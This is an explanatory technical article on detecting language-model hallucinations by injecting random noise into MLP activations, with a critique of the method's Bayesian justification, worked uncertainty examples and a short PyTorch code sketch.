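# Detecting language model hallucinations by adding noise to weights or activations

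## Repeated sampling and the two kinds of uncertainty

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One family of methods detects them by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, since a model that gives different answers is more likely to be wrong. These methods require extra runs of the model, but no reference answer or further training.

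Usually all the answers come from one fixed model, and they differ because the program picks at random among likely words. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (2025), Liu, Pourreza and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research and the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed also adding small random numbers to some of the values inside the network. They draw new numbers for each answer, so every answer comes from a slightly different model. Disagreement among the answers then reflects uncertainty about which model is right as well as the randomness of word choice. In their experiments, this disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones better than disagreement from random word choice alone.

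### What counts as a hallucination

Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but incorrect answer. In their experiments, they count any answer that is wrong according to a benchmark's answer key, so a slip in multiplication counts as much as an invented fact. Their benchmarks are GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense) and TriviaQA (short trivia questions). In their case study on GSM8K, they label each question rather than each reply. They draw ten answers to a question and count it as a hallucination if the most frequent answer is wrong.

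*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a narrower class of errors, which it calls confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The paper distinguishes confabulations from common misconceptions that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time. Repeated sampling is suited to detecting confabulations but not repeated misconceptions. Yet the paper's main tests, like those of Liu and colleagues, score a detector against all wrong answers, so a detector is penalized for missing consistent errors that resampling one model could hardly expose.

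The benchmark definition also leaves out faithfulness, which means support in a given source. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, separates faithfulness from factuality, which means agreement with the world. A true sentence in a summary is factual but unfaithful if the document being summarised doesn't support it. Questions with short answers and no accompanying document do not test for this.

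Long texts raise another difficulty, because a single verdict on a whole biography cannot show which of its claims are false. Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people by breaking them into 150 factual claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and sampling answers to those questions. They could not simply regenerate each sentence and compare, because the new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described a profession. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from such different settings are not directly comparable. Results on GSM8K or TriviaQA are therefore evidence about short answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and a detector for summaries or biographies would need its own tests.

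### Sampling answers and flagging questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With a temperature T, the probability of token v given logits z is

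$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

Temperature sampling draws the next token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Because each token becomes part of the context for later tokens, one unusual draw early in a worked solution can lead to a different final answer.

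As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit, which greedy decoding picks at every step. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer, because a likely continuation may follow a less likely first word. But it removes chance from the choice of tokens, so a fixed model should always return the same answer.

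In practice, greedy decoding can still produce different outputs for the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on how the hardware groups its work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a greedy run of the model Qwen3-8B whose output changed at the 58th token when the machine processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such differences to low-precision arithmetic and finds that they nearly vanish at 32-bit precision. Some experiments combine greedy decoding with noise so that the noise is the only source of variation. Some of the variation they measure may still come from rounding, though there is no reason to expect much.

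None of these probabilities measures truth. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the frequencies of the training text, and Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A probable sentence is a typical sentence. Detection by repeated sampling therefore relies on an indirect sign, the agreement among answers, and it turns that sign into a rule:

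1. Draw K answers to the question x. Call the set Y.
2. Compute a dispersion measure H(Y), a number that grows as the answers disagree more.
3. Flag the question as a likely hallucination if H(Y) is at or above a threshold τ, and accept the answer otherwise.

Liu and colleagues mostly use K = 10. Of the many dispersion measures, they most often use the entropy of the frequencies of the distinct final answers. Their proposal changes only how step 1 produces its answers.

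A lower threshold τ catches more errors but also flags more correct answers, so there is no single correct setting. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, suppose a model gets three questions wrong, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, all except 0.2 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Ties normally count as half a success. They are common here because the score is exactly zero whenever all ten answers to a question agree, which happens on many questions.

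A detector that scores at random gets an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The best method of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 79% over 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, so 79% is not the share of flagged answers that are wrong. That share depends on the threshold and on how often the model errs.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

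Sampled answers can differ for reasons unrelated to error. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several that come from language itself: a question may be ambiguous, a request for a joke has many good replies, and one fact can be worded in several ways. It also gives the example of a fair coin, where more training would not let a model predict heads with a probability better than one half. This kind of variation, which would remain even if the right model were known, is called aleatoric uncertainty.

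Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Training data are finite, and many different settings of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could fit them about equally well. When those settings lead to different answers, the training data don't determine which answer is right, though more data could in principle. Statisticians describe the plausible settings with a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data.

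Entropy makes the distinction exact. For a set of possible answers with probabilities p, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y),$$

which comes out in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when one answer has probability 1, and for two answers it reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, when they are equally likely. Write ω for the weights, x for the question and y for the answer, and let 𝔼 stand for the average over plausible weights. Then, in the form that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out in their review,

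$$H\big[\mathbb{E}_\omega\, p(y\mid x,\omega)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\, H\big[p(y\mid x,\omega)\big] \;+\; I(y;\omega\mid x).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the pooled predictions of all plausible models. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of each model's own predictions. The remaining term, I, is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which equals the average amount that learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

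Two models are enough to see how this works. Let them be equally plausible and let the only possible answers be A and B.

| Probability of A under model 1 | Probability of A under model 2 | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

In every row the pooled probability of A is one half, so the total is always 0.693. If both models split evenly between A and B, the uncertainty is all aleatoric, because each model has an entropy of 0.693 by itself and finding out which one is right would tell us nothing about the answer. If model 1 always answers A and model 2 always answers B, each has an entropy of zero. The uncertainty is then all epistemic, since finding out which model is right would tell us the answer.

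Now suppose that only model 1 is available and that it always answers A. Drawing more samples does not help, and neither does raising the temperature, because a probability of exactly 1 stays at 1 for any finite T. The dispersion is zero, so the rule accepts A even if B is correct. If one of the two models is instead picked at random before each answer, the chance that ten answers all agree is 1 in 512.

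Real models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly 1, so the 0.9 and 0.1 row is more realistic. In that row, ten answers from model 1 alone are all A about 35% of the time. The other runs include at least one B, so ordinary sampling gives a weak signal, whereas it gave none in the extreme case.

In the last row, the two models have different top answers, yet the epistemic part is only 0.020 nats because each model's distribution is nearly flat. Gillis and Trappenberg report the known criticism that mutual information can understate real disagreement between models that each have a diffuse distribution. A detector that scores total uncertainty avoids this problem, but its score also includes all the harmless variation in answers.

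It is less certain how well this clean split applies to language models. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same spread may count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the family of models considered. *Position* (2026) notes that the usual reading of the identity also assumes that some model in the family can represent the true process behind the data. Aboulalaâ points out that this is generally false for language models.

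Sampling tokens from one model also captures some epistemic uncertainty. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a hard question, its output probabilities tend to flatten, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes that flattening as epistemic. This is presumably why ordinary sampling catches as many errors as it does. Liu and colleagues accordingly say that temperature sampling captures *mainly* aleatoric uncertainty. It still doesn't show how other models consistent with the same training data would answer.

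Comparing models can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling from one model misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and examined the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least. In those cases, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This supports consulting more than one model, but the comparison used distinct language models, which can differ far more than slightly disturbed copies of one network. It doesn't show whether noise produces copies different enough to give the same benefit.

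### Where the noise enters the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The ones that Liu and colleagues tested have between 18 and 40. For each token in the text the network keeps a long list of numbers, its current state, and each layer updates that state in two stages. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) then works on each token's state separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplified form as two equations, where h is the state on entry to the layer:

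$$u = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = u + \text{MLP}(u).$$

Inside the MLP block, a typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols, unit i computes

$$h_i^{\text{out}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \theta_{ij}\, h_j^{\text{in}} + \gamma_i\Big),$$

with weights θ, bias γ and nonlinear function σ. The result is an activation, as is any other number that the network computes while it processes a token. Training fixes the weights and biases once and for all, whereas the activations change with every token. Noise injection, in the version that Liu and colleagues mainly use, adds its random numbers to the activations of MLP blocks.

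The plus signs in the two layer equations are the skip connections. Each block adds its output to the state instead of replacing it, so the state is a running sum of everything earlier blocks contributed. According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), features from much earlier layers are still present in that sum, though later layers can no longer pick them out individually. The same holds for noise. A random number added at layer 20 of a 32-layer model becomes part of layer 21's input and can alter what every later layer computes. Temperature, by contrast, acts only on the final logits.

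## From a Bayesian posterior to noise in the activations

In the two-model example, someone could pick a model at random before each answer because both models were at hand. A released language model comes alone, so Liu and colleagues need a way to produce other plausible ones. They start from the quantity that a Bayesian statistician would want. This is the probability of an answer averaged over all settings of the weights, with each setting counted according to its posterior probability:

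$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, \omega)\; p(\omega\mid D)\; d\omega.$$

D is the training data, y_t is token t of the answer, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. The product is the probability that one network assigns to the whole answer. The integral averages that probability over networks.

To sample from this distribution, one draws a set of weights from the posterior, generates a complete answer with it, and draws new weights for the next answer. The weights must stay fixed throughout an answer because the product over tokens is inside the integral over weights. Suppose the posterior contains two equally likely models, one that always writes "A A" and one that always writes "B B". Drawing one model per answer produces each of these half the time. If a new model were drawn before each token, half of the answers would mix A and B, which neither model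 would do.

The difficulty lies in the posterior. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\omega\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where p(ω) is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. Computing p(D | ω) for a single setting of the weights takes a pass through the entire training text, which can run to trillions of tokens. Computing p(D) takes the same work for every possible setting, and the nonlinear layers leave no formula that would shorten it. Even if each weight had only two candidate values, a model with 7 billion weights would have 2 to the power of 7 billion settings. Companies that release weights also seldom release the training text, so an outsider usually can't evaluate even the numerator.

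### Earlier approximations and what they require

Researchers have worked on approximate posteriors for neural networks since the early 1990s. In variational inference, they choose a simple family of distributions q_φ(ω), for instance an independent Gaussian for every weight, and adjust its parameters φ until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. They can't measure the distance directly, since the posterior is unknown, but they can maximise a substitute. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, write it as

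$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p(D\mid\omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big).$$

The first term is high when weights drawn from q_φ fit the training data. The second penalises q_φ for departing from the prior (KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another). The balance between the two terms determines the width of q_φ. A weight that the data constrain tightly gets a narrow distribution, because a wide one would worsen the fit, while a weight that has little effect on the fit keeps a wide one. Fitting q_φ requires a prior, the training data and an optimisation over at least two numbers per weight.

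Monte Carlo dropout is less demanding. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network depends less on any one of them. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) keeps dropout on after training, runs the network many times on the same image, and treats each run as a draw from an approximate posterior. This interpretation requires a network trained with dropout, and Liu and colleagues note that the LLaMA models don't use it. Dropout can still be switched on in a model trained without it, but the model's weights will not have adapted to the zeroed activations.

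A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained separately from a different random start. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) calls ensembles "not truly a Bayesian approach", because the members converge to different local optima, but accepts them as a rough approximation to the posterior. Ensembles are hard to use with large language models because five members would require five complete training runs.

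The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training objective at that point, so a sharp peak gives a narrow Gaussian. Measuring the curvature normally requires training data. The full curvature matrix also has a row and a column for every weight, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights, so people simplify the matrix or apply the method to a small part of the network.

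Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) also restricted the problem to a small part when they brought such methods to Llama-2-7B in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned small added matrices, called adapters, on multiple-choice questions and recorded how the adapter weights changed during training. They then sampled from a Gaussian with the mean and spread of those recorded weights. They compared this method with dropout, ensembles and Laplace, all applied to fine-tuned adapters. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no such record of its training, and hallucination detection by repeated sampling was appealing because it required no training.

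### The surrogate distribution

Liu and colleagues skip the fitting. They replace the posterior with a surrogate distribution q(ω) that leaves nearly all the weights at their released values, written ω̂, and lets only a chosen set S vary within a fixed range:

$$q(\omega) = \prod_{i\notin S}\delta(\omega_i - \hat\omega_i)\;\prod_{i\in S} U\big(\omega_i;\ \hat\omega_i,\ \hat\omega_i+\alpha\big).$$

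The symbol δ stands for a distribution with all its probability at a single point, and U for the uniform distribution between two limits. The noise magnitude α is therefore the largest amount by which any weight in S can rise. Replacing p(ω | D) with q(ω) makes sampling easy, since it only requires adding fresh random numbers to the weights in S before generating each answer.

For S they choose the biases of MLP blocks, so the surrogate has no spread in the rest of the network's weights. These biases are a tiny part of the network. Hugging Face's *Inner-Adaptor-Architecture / modeling_llama_iaa.py* gives default settings of 32 layers and a state of 4,096 numbers for a 7-billion-weight Llama. One output bias for each of those numbers in every layer would make 131,072 biases, or about two for every 100,000 weights.

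Llama models, moreover, don't have these biases. The Llama 2 code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.q_align.modeling_llama2* creates all three weight matrices of the MLP block with the bias switched off. The computation still works, because a missing bias is equivalent to a bias of zero and the noise adds a small one. But the missing biases weaken the Bayesian interpretation. Liu and colleagues' noise is centered on zero because the architecture's designers left the biases out. Training didn't adjust this value to fit the data, so the training data affect neither the position nor the width of the part of q(ω) that varies.

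### From weight noise to bias noise

If the uncertainty is about the weights in general, it seems odd to disturb only the biases. Liu and colleagues answer with a short derivation that treats noise in the biases as a stand-in for noise in the weights. Take unit i of an MLP block, with inputs h_j, a row of weights θ_ij and bias γ_i, and add the same random number ε_i to every weight in the row:

$$\sum_j (\theta_{ij}+\varepsilon_i)\,h_j + \gamma_i \;=\; \sum_j \theta_{ij}h_j + \Big(\gamma_i + \varepsilon_i\sum_j h_j\Big).$$

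The noise is now in the bracket with the bias. If the inputs always add up to about the same amount c, the bracket is γ_i + cε_i, a bias with noise of a fixed size.

Both assumptions are strong. Nothing about uncertain weights suggests that thousands of them should rise together by the same amount. The more natural choice is a separate draw ε_ij from U(0, β) for each weight, and then the total disturbance of the unit has

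$$\text{mean } \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j h_j, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\beta^2}{12}\sum_j h_j^2.$$

Kingma and colleagues obtain the same kind of variance for Gaussian weights, a sum of squared inputs, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. The mean and variance of the disturbance both depend on the input, unlike those of bias noise. The table shows this difference for two small inputs, giving the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance with β = 0.1 and bias noise from U(0, 0.4), which matches the shared noise on the first input.

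| Inputs h | Separate noise on each weight | One shared value for the row | Bias noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.20 ± 0.058 | 0.20 ± 0.115 | 0.20 ± 0.115 |
| (3, −3, 1, −1) | 0 ± 0.129 | 0 ± 0 | 0.20 ± 0.115 |

On the second input, the shared noise cancels out, and separate noise on each weight disturbs the unit more than twice as strongly as on the first. The bias noise has the same effect on both inputs.

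This matters for hallucination detection because a detector should find more uncertainty where training data is sparse. When a straight line is fitted to a cloud of points, uncertainty about only its height makes predictions equally uncertain everywhere, while uncertainty about its slope makes them more uncertain further from the middle of the cloud. Weights act like slopes and biases like heights, so replacing weight noise with bias noise in a layer removes that layer's extra uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

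Bias noise can still produce more disagreement on some questions than on others, because the later layers' response to it depends on the text. Noise changes the answer more easily when the hidden state is close to the boundary between two answers. Disagreement therefore reflects how sensitive the later layers are, which may well be enough to detect errors. But the derivation gives no reason why this sensitivity should depend on the amount of training data.

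The derivation would hold better at some points in the model if the noise had a mean of zero. Llama models rescale the state before each MLP block so that its root mean square is roughly constant, apart from learned scale factors. The sum of squares in the variance formula therefore changes little from token to token at the block's input, but the plain sum in the mean can vary. Llama models do not rescale the inputs to the block's last matrix this way, so both sums can vary there.

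### From bias noise to activation noise

The last move is from the bias to the activation. In the simplified unit described earlier, the bias sits inside the nonlinear function σ. Write z for the sum of the unit's weighted inputs and its bias. Adding ε to the bias gives σ(z + ε), while adding it to the activation gives σ(z) + ε. For small noise,

$$\sigma(z+\varepsilon) \approx \sigma(z) + \sigma'(z)\,\varepsilon,$$

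where σ′(z) is the slope of the function at z. Many current models use the function SiLU, defined as z/(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope is close to 0 for very negative z, one half at z = 0, and close to 1 for large z. A fixed amount of bias noise could therefore reach the activation almost whole or hardly at all, depending on the token.

Whether this is a problem depends on where the noise goes in. Code for Llama 3 on Hugging Face gives the MLP block as

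$$\text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Two matrices expand the state x, SiLU acts on one of the two results, and W_down brings their product back to the original size. In the 7-billion-weight Llama, the lists inside the block have 11,008 entries and the output has 4,096.

Liu and colleagues' noise has the same dimension as the model's state, 4,096, and an appendix refers to the "MLP output". Both details indicate that the noise is added after W_down. This is consistent with pyvene, the software library they used. An example in Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene* overwrites a component named "mlp_output" with a list of zeros as long as the model's state. No nonlinear function follows W_down within the block, and a bias on W_down would be added directly to the output.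 Noise in that bias is therefore exactly equivalent to noise in the output activation, provided that the noise, like a bias, stays the same for every token of the answer.

Adding noise to the activations instead of the stored biases saves computation. A graphics processor can write ten answers to a question in parallel by stacking their states into a table, with one row per answer, and multiplying the whole table by each weight matrix in a single operation. Changing a bias stored in the model would change it for all ten rows, so ten different models would take ten separate passes. Noise added to the activations can differ from row to row, so ten slightly different models can run in one pass, with one copy of the weights in memory.

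Using a separate weight matrix for each noisy copy would take far more computation. W_down in the 7-billion-weight Llama has about 45 million entries, so ten noisy copies for one layer would take about 450 million random numbers, compared with 40,960 for noise in the output. The processor would also have to do ten small multiplications instead of one large one. Kingma and colleagues made this argument for training in 2015, using the example of a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, where sampling activations cut the random numbers needed by a factor of a thousand. Kendall and Gal ran into the problem with an image network that had dropout throughout. Limited memory made it hard to run the samples in parallel, so taking 50 samples often made the network 50 times slower.

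Kingma and colleagues, however, compute the activation noise that their weight noise implies, so its variance changes with the input, whereas Liu and colleagues use the same noise range for every input. Keeping this dependence would take very little computation if all weights in a matrix had independent noise with zero mean and equal variance. The standard deviation of the activation noise is then proportional to the length of the input vector, so the program would only have to multiply the noise by that length. The match to weight noise would be imperfect, since the disturbances at different tokens would still be too strongly correlated, but this would restore part of what the bias derivation loses.

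### A distribution with the released model at its corner

Noise drawn from U(0, α) shifts the surrogate's centre away from the released weights, although Liu and colleagues describe it as centred on them. The noise raises each disturbed bias by α/2 on average, with a standard deviation of α/√12. For α = 0.07, the average shift is 0.035 and the standard deviation is only 0.020. The possible noise values form a box with one dimension per disturbed bias, and the released model is at one corner.

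A shift that is the same for all ten answers can't by itself make them disagree. It moves the sampled models away from the released one, and the random part then spreads them around the new centre. The shift accounts for three quarters of the noise's mean square, whatever the value of α. The sampled models are therefore closer to each other than to the released model, whose errors they are meant to reveal. In a layer with 4,096 output activations and α = 0.07, for example, a disturbed output is about 2.6 away from the undisturbed one, while two outputs disturbed by separate draws are only about 1.8 apart.

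Liu and colleagues argue for non-negative noise because SiLU's values are mostly positive and never fall below about −0.28, so such noise would keep the activations close to their usual range. This is reasonable for SiLU's output, but it doesn't apply to the block's output, where the noise is added, because that can take either sign. The block multiplies SiLU's output by W_up x, which can be positive or negative, and W_down then mixes the products using weights of both signs.

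A posterior for a well-fitted model should have most of its probability around the trained weights, so a distribution that starts at those weights and extends in one direction doesn't resemble one. This doesn't show that one-sided noise is worse at detecting errors. The shift might even help, if it moves the model to a point where uncertain answers change more easily. Liu and colleagues also tested noise with other shapes and means to see what difference it makes.

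### Where the width comes from

Each of the earlier approximations got at least part of its spread from the data or from training. Variational inference weighs fit against the prior, Laplace measures curvature, and Onal and colleagues record how the weights moved during training. Liu and colleagues instead tune α separately for each benchmark, even when the model is the same. Tuning per benchmark is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian reading. A posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the training data, so a single model can't have a wider posterior for trivia than for arithmetic.

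Tuning has precedents. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, describes setting the dropout probability by grid search or Bayesian optimisation, with smaller probabilities giving less predictive uncertainty. Onal and colleagues include a scale factor that widens or narrows their Gaussian, but they left it at 1. In both cases, however, training shapes the distribution. Gal's networks learn their weights under dropout, and Onal and colleagues' scale factor multiplies a spread that they measured.

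Liu and colleagues defend their surrogate by noting that posteriors narrow as training data grow. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so its posterior should lie close to the released weights, and a narrow distribution there should be a fair substitute. They cite Kendall and Gal, who trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs using a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, reports the same general pattern, with estimated epistemic uncertainty falling significantly as training observations increased in all six datasets for one version of its method and in five of the six for another. It notes that this applies to adding labelled examples, since recording more features for each example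 tends to raise epistemic uncertainty.

Kendall and Gal's results don't fully support the defence. Make3D has only 400 training images, far less data than a language model is trained on. Their variance also measures the spread of the network's predictions, whereas Liu and colleagues need a claim about the width of a distribution over weights. The spread can shrink without that distribution narrowing. Kendall and Gal's architecture applies dropout with a probability of 0.2 however many images there are, so the noise did not narrow as the data grew, but networks trained on more images under this noise still gave steadier predictions. Llama models were never trained under noise, so there is no guarantee that they have become steady on familiar questions in the same way.

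More training data didn't always reduce epistemic variance on unfamiliar images. Kendall and Gal trained another network to label street scenes and tested it on photographs of rooms. Its epistemic variance, in thousandths, was 10.9 with a quarter of the training images and 11.8 with all of them, compared with 1.36 on street scenes when fully trained. The depth network's variance on unfamiliar images did fall, from 15.0 to 4.87, but it stayed higher than on familiar ones. This is encouraging for hallucination detection, because unfamiliar questions are the ones that should stand out. It also means that a large training set is no reason to expect one narrow width to suit every question.

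The measured spread can also be small when training data is scarce. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in networks with very many parameters, sometimes even with little training data, where theory predicts the opposite. The effect appeared on standard image datasets with both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Language models are much larger than those networks, so if the effect carries over, a small spread could come from the estimation method as easily as from plentiful data.

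Taken literally, the narrowing argument also implies a posterior too narrow for detection. When a posterior over P quantities is close to a Gaussian, the log-probability of a typical draw is about P/2 nats below the peak, or about 65,000 nats for the 131,072 output biases of the 32-layer Llama. Over a training text of one trillion tokens, that raises the model's average loss by less than a ten-millionth of a nat per token. Noise strong enough to change the answers to school mathematics problems very probably raises the loss by more than that, so any workable α would have to be wider than the strict posterior over these biases. One may want a wider distribution because, for instance, no setting of the weights represents the true process behind the text, or one may hold that the exact shape matters little in very large networks, but in either case how much wider to make it is still a choice.

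*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, shows how the data could limit the noise. It addresses the reverse problem, which is that ensembles built by resampling the data get all their uncertainty from the data, so their members can agree without good reason about situations absent from it. The paper's remedy is to attach a fixed random network to each member before training. The member then learns to cancel that network's effect wherever there are data, while the random differences remain elsewhere. Liu and colleagues add their noise after training, so nothing in the network has learned to cancel it on familiar questions.

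The best general defence of the Bayesian label is in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*: every Bayesian method in deep learning is approximate, so methods should be ranked by how closely they reproduce the true predictive distribution, whatever their designers intended. That standard is fair to Liu and colleagues, whose method could come close to the predictive integral even though its derivation has gaps. But nobody can check this for a language model with billions of weights, because the integral can't be computed. Liu and colleagues instead judge their surrogate by how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, and a method that measured only how easily noise changes an answer could do that equally well.

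## Injecting the noise: place, shape, size and duration

Noise injection requires choosing which layers receive the noise, what distribution it comes from, how large it is and how long one draw lasts. Liu and colleagues use the following procedure for a question x.

1. Choose a set of layers, a noise magnitude α, a temperature T and a number of answers K.
2. Draw a vector ε of independent random numbers from U(0, α), one for each entry of the model's state.
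3. Run the network on the text so far. In every chosen layer, add ε to the output of the MLP block before that output joins the state.
4. Turn the final logits into probabilities at temperature T, draw the next token and append it to the text.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same ε until the answer is complete.
6. Return to step 2 for a new ε, and continue until there are K answers.

If u is the state after the attention part, a chosen layer therefore computes

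$$h_{\text{next}} = u + \text{MLP}(u) + \varepsilon,$$

and the other layers work as before. Within one answer, ε is the same at every token and in every chosen layer. The K answers then go to a dispersion measure and a threshold, as with any other sampled answers. With α = 0 the procedure is ordinary temperature sampling.

This Python function sketches the procedure for a Llama model in Hugging Face's Transformers library and generates all K answers in parallel:

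```python
def noisy_answers(model, prompt, layers, alpha, T, K):
    eps = alpha * torch.rand(K, 1, model.config.hidden_size,
                             device=model.device, dtype=model.dtype)
    def add_noise(module, inputs, output):
        return output + eps
    hooks = [model.model.layers[l].mlp.register_forward_hook(add_noise)
             for l in layers]
    answers = model.generate(**prompt, do_sample=True, temperature=T,
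                             num_return_sequences=K, max_new_tokens=512)
    for hook in hooks:
        hook.remove()
    return answers
```

The table `eps` has one row per answer, and the 1 in its shape makes PyTorch reuse that row at every token. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes computing. Here the hook adds noise to the MLP output. Removing the hooks restores the released model, because the code never changes the stored weights.

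Liu and colleagues used pyvene, a library that manages such hooks. An example in Stanford NLP's tutorial is very close to their method. It multiplies the vector for the word "Happy" by 0.3 and adds the result to the output of every MLP block while a small model writes a story. Replacing that vector with a random one for each answer gives noise injection.

Liu and colleagues report no extra latency, which is plausible because an MLP block in the 7-billion-weight Llama performs about 135 million multiplications per token, and the noise adds only 4,096 additions. Storing ε at 16-bit precision takes about 8 kilobytes per answer. The method still requires generating K answers instead of one.

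### Noise while the model reads the question

Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the noise also applies while the model processes the question. Their derivation implies that it should, since the same weights handle both the question and the answer. The function above follows the derivation. In pyvene, this depends on the option `intervene_on_prompt`, which is off by default. Stanford NLP's reference page *pyvene.models.intervenable_base.IntervenableModel* describes the option as restricting the change to the prompt. Checking which tokens the noise reaches would help anyone reproducing the method.

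The difference matters most for short answers. The network computes the probabilities for the first token of the answer while it processes the last token of the question. If that step has no noise, these probabilities are the same as in the unmodified model, and under greedy decoding all K answers begin with the same token. This has little effect on a long arithmetic solution, but the answer to a trivia question may be only one token long, in which case all K answers would be identical.

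Leaving the question undisturbed saves computation, because the network can process it once and reuse the result for every answer. If noise is added to the question, the network has to process it K times. The extra computation could be considerable for prompts that contain long documents or many worked examples.

### One draw for the whole answer

Keeping the noise ε fixed throughout an answer means that one slightly altered model generates the whole answer, as the Bayesian integral requires. *Many Minds from One Model* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested a related method on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 46.4% with fixed noise and 40.2% with noise redrawn at every token.

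Fixed noise also has a more lasting effect. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones by taking weighted averages. If the noise is new at every token, an even average over 100 tokens shrinks its random part to a tenth of its size. Averaging leaves a constant vector unchanged, so fixed noise can push a whole answer in one direction. It works like the steering vectors that interpretability researchers add to activations, except that its direction is random for each answer instead of chosen for its meaning.

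### The same draw in every layer

Another choice is whether to add the same noise vector to every chosen layer or draw a new one for each. Liu and colleagues compared the two using GSM8K and Llama-3.2-3B. The AUROC was 76.53 without noise, 80.20 with separate vectors and 82.70 with a shared one. Separate vectors gave about 60% of the gain from a shared vector.

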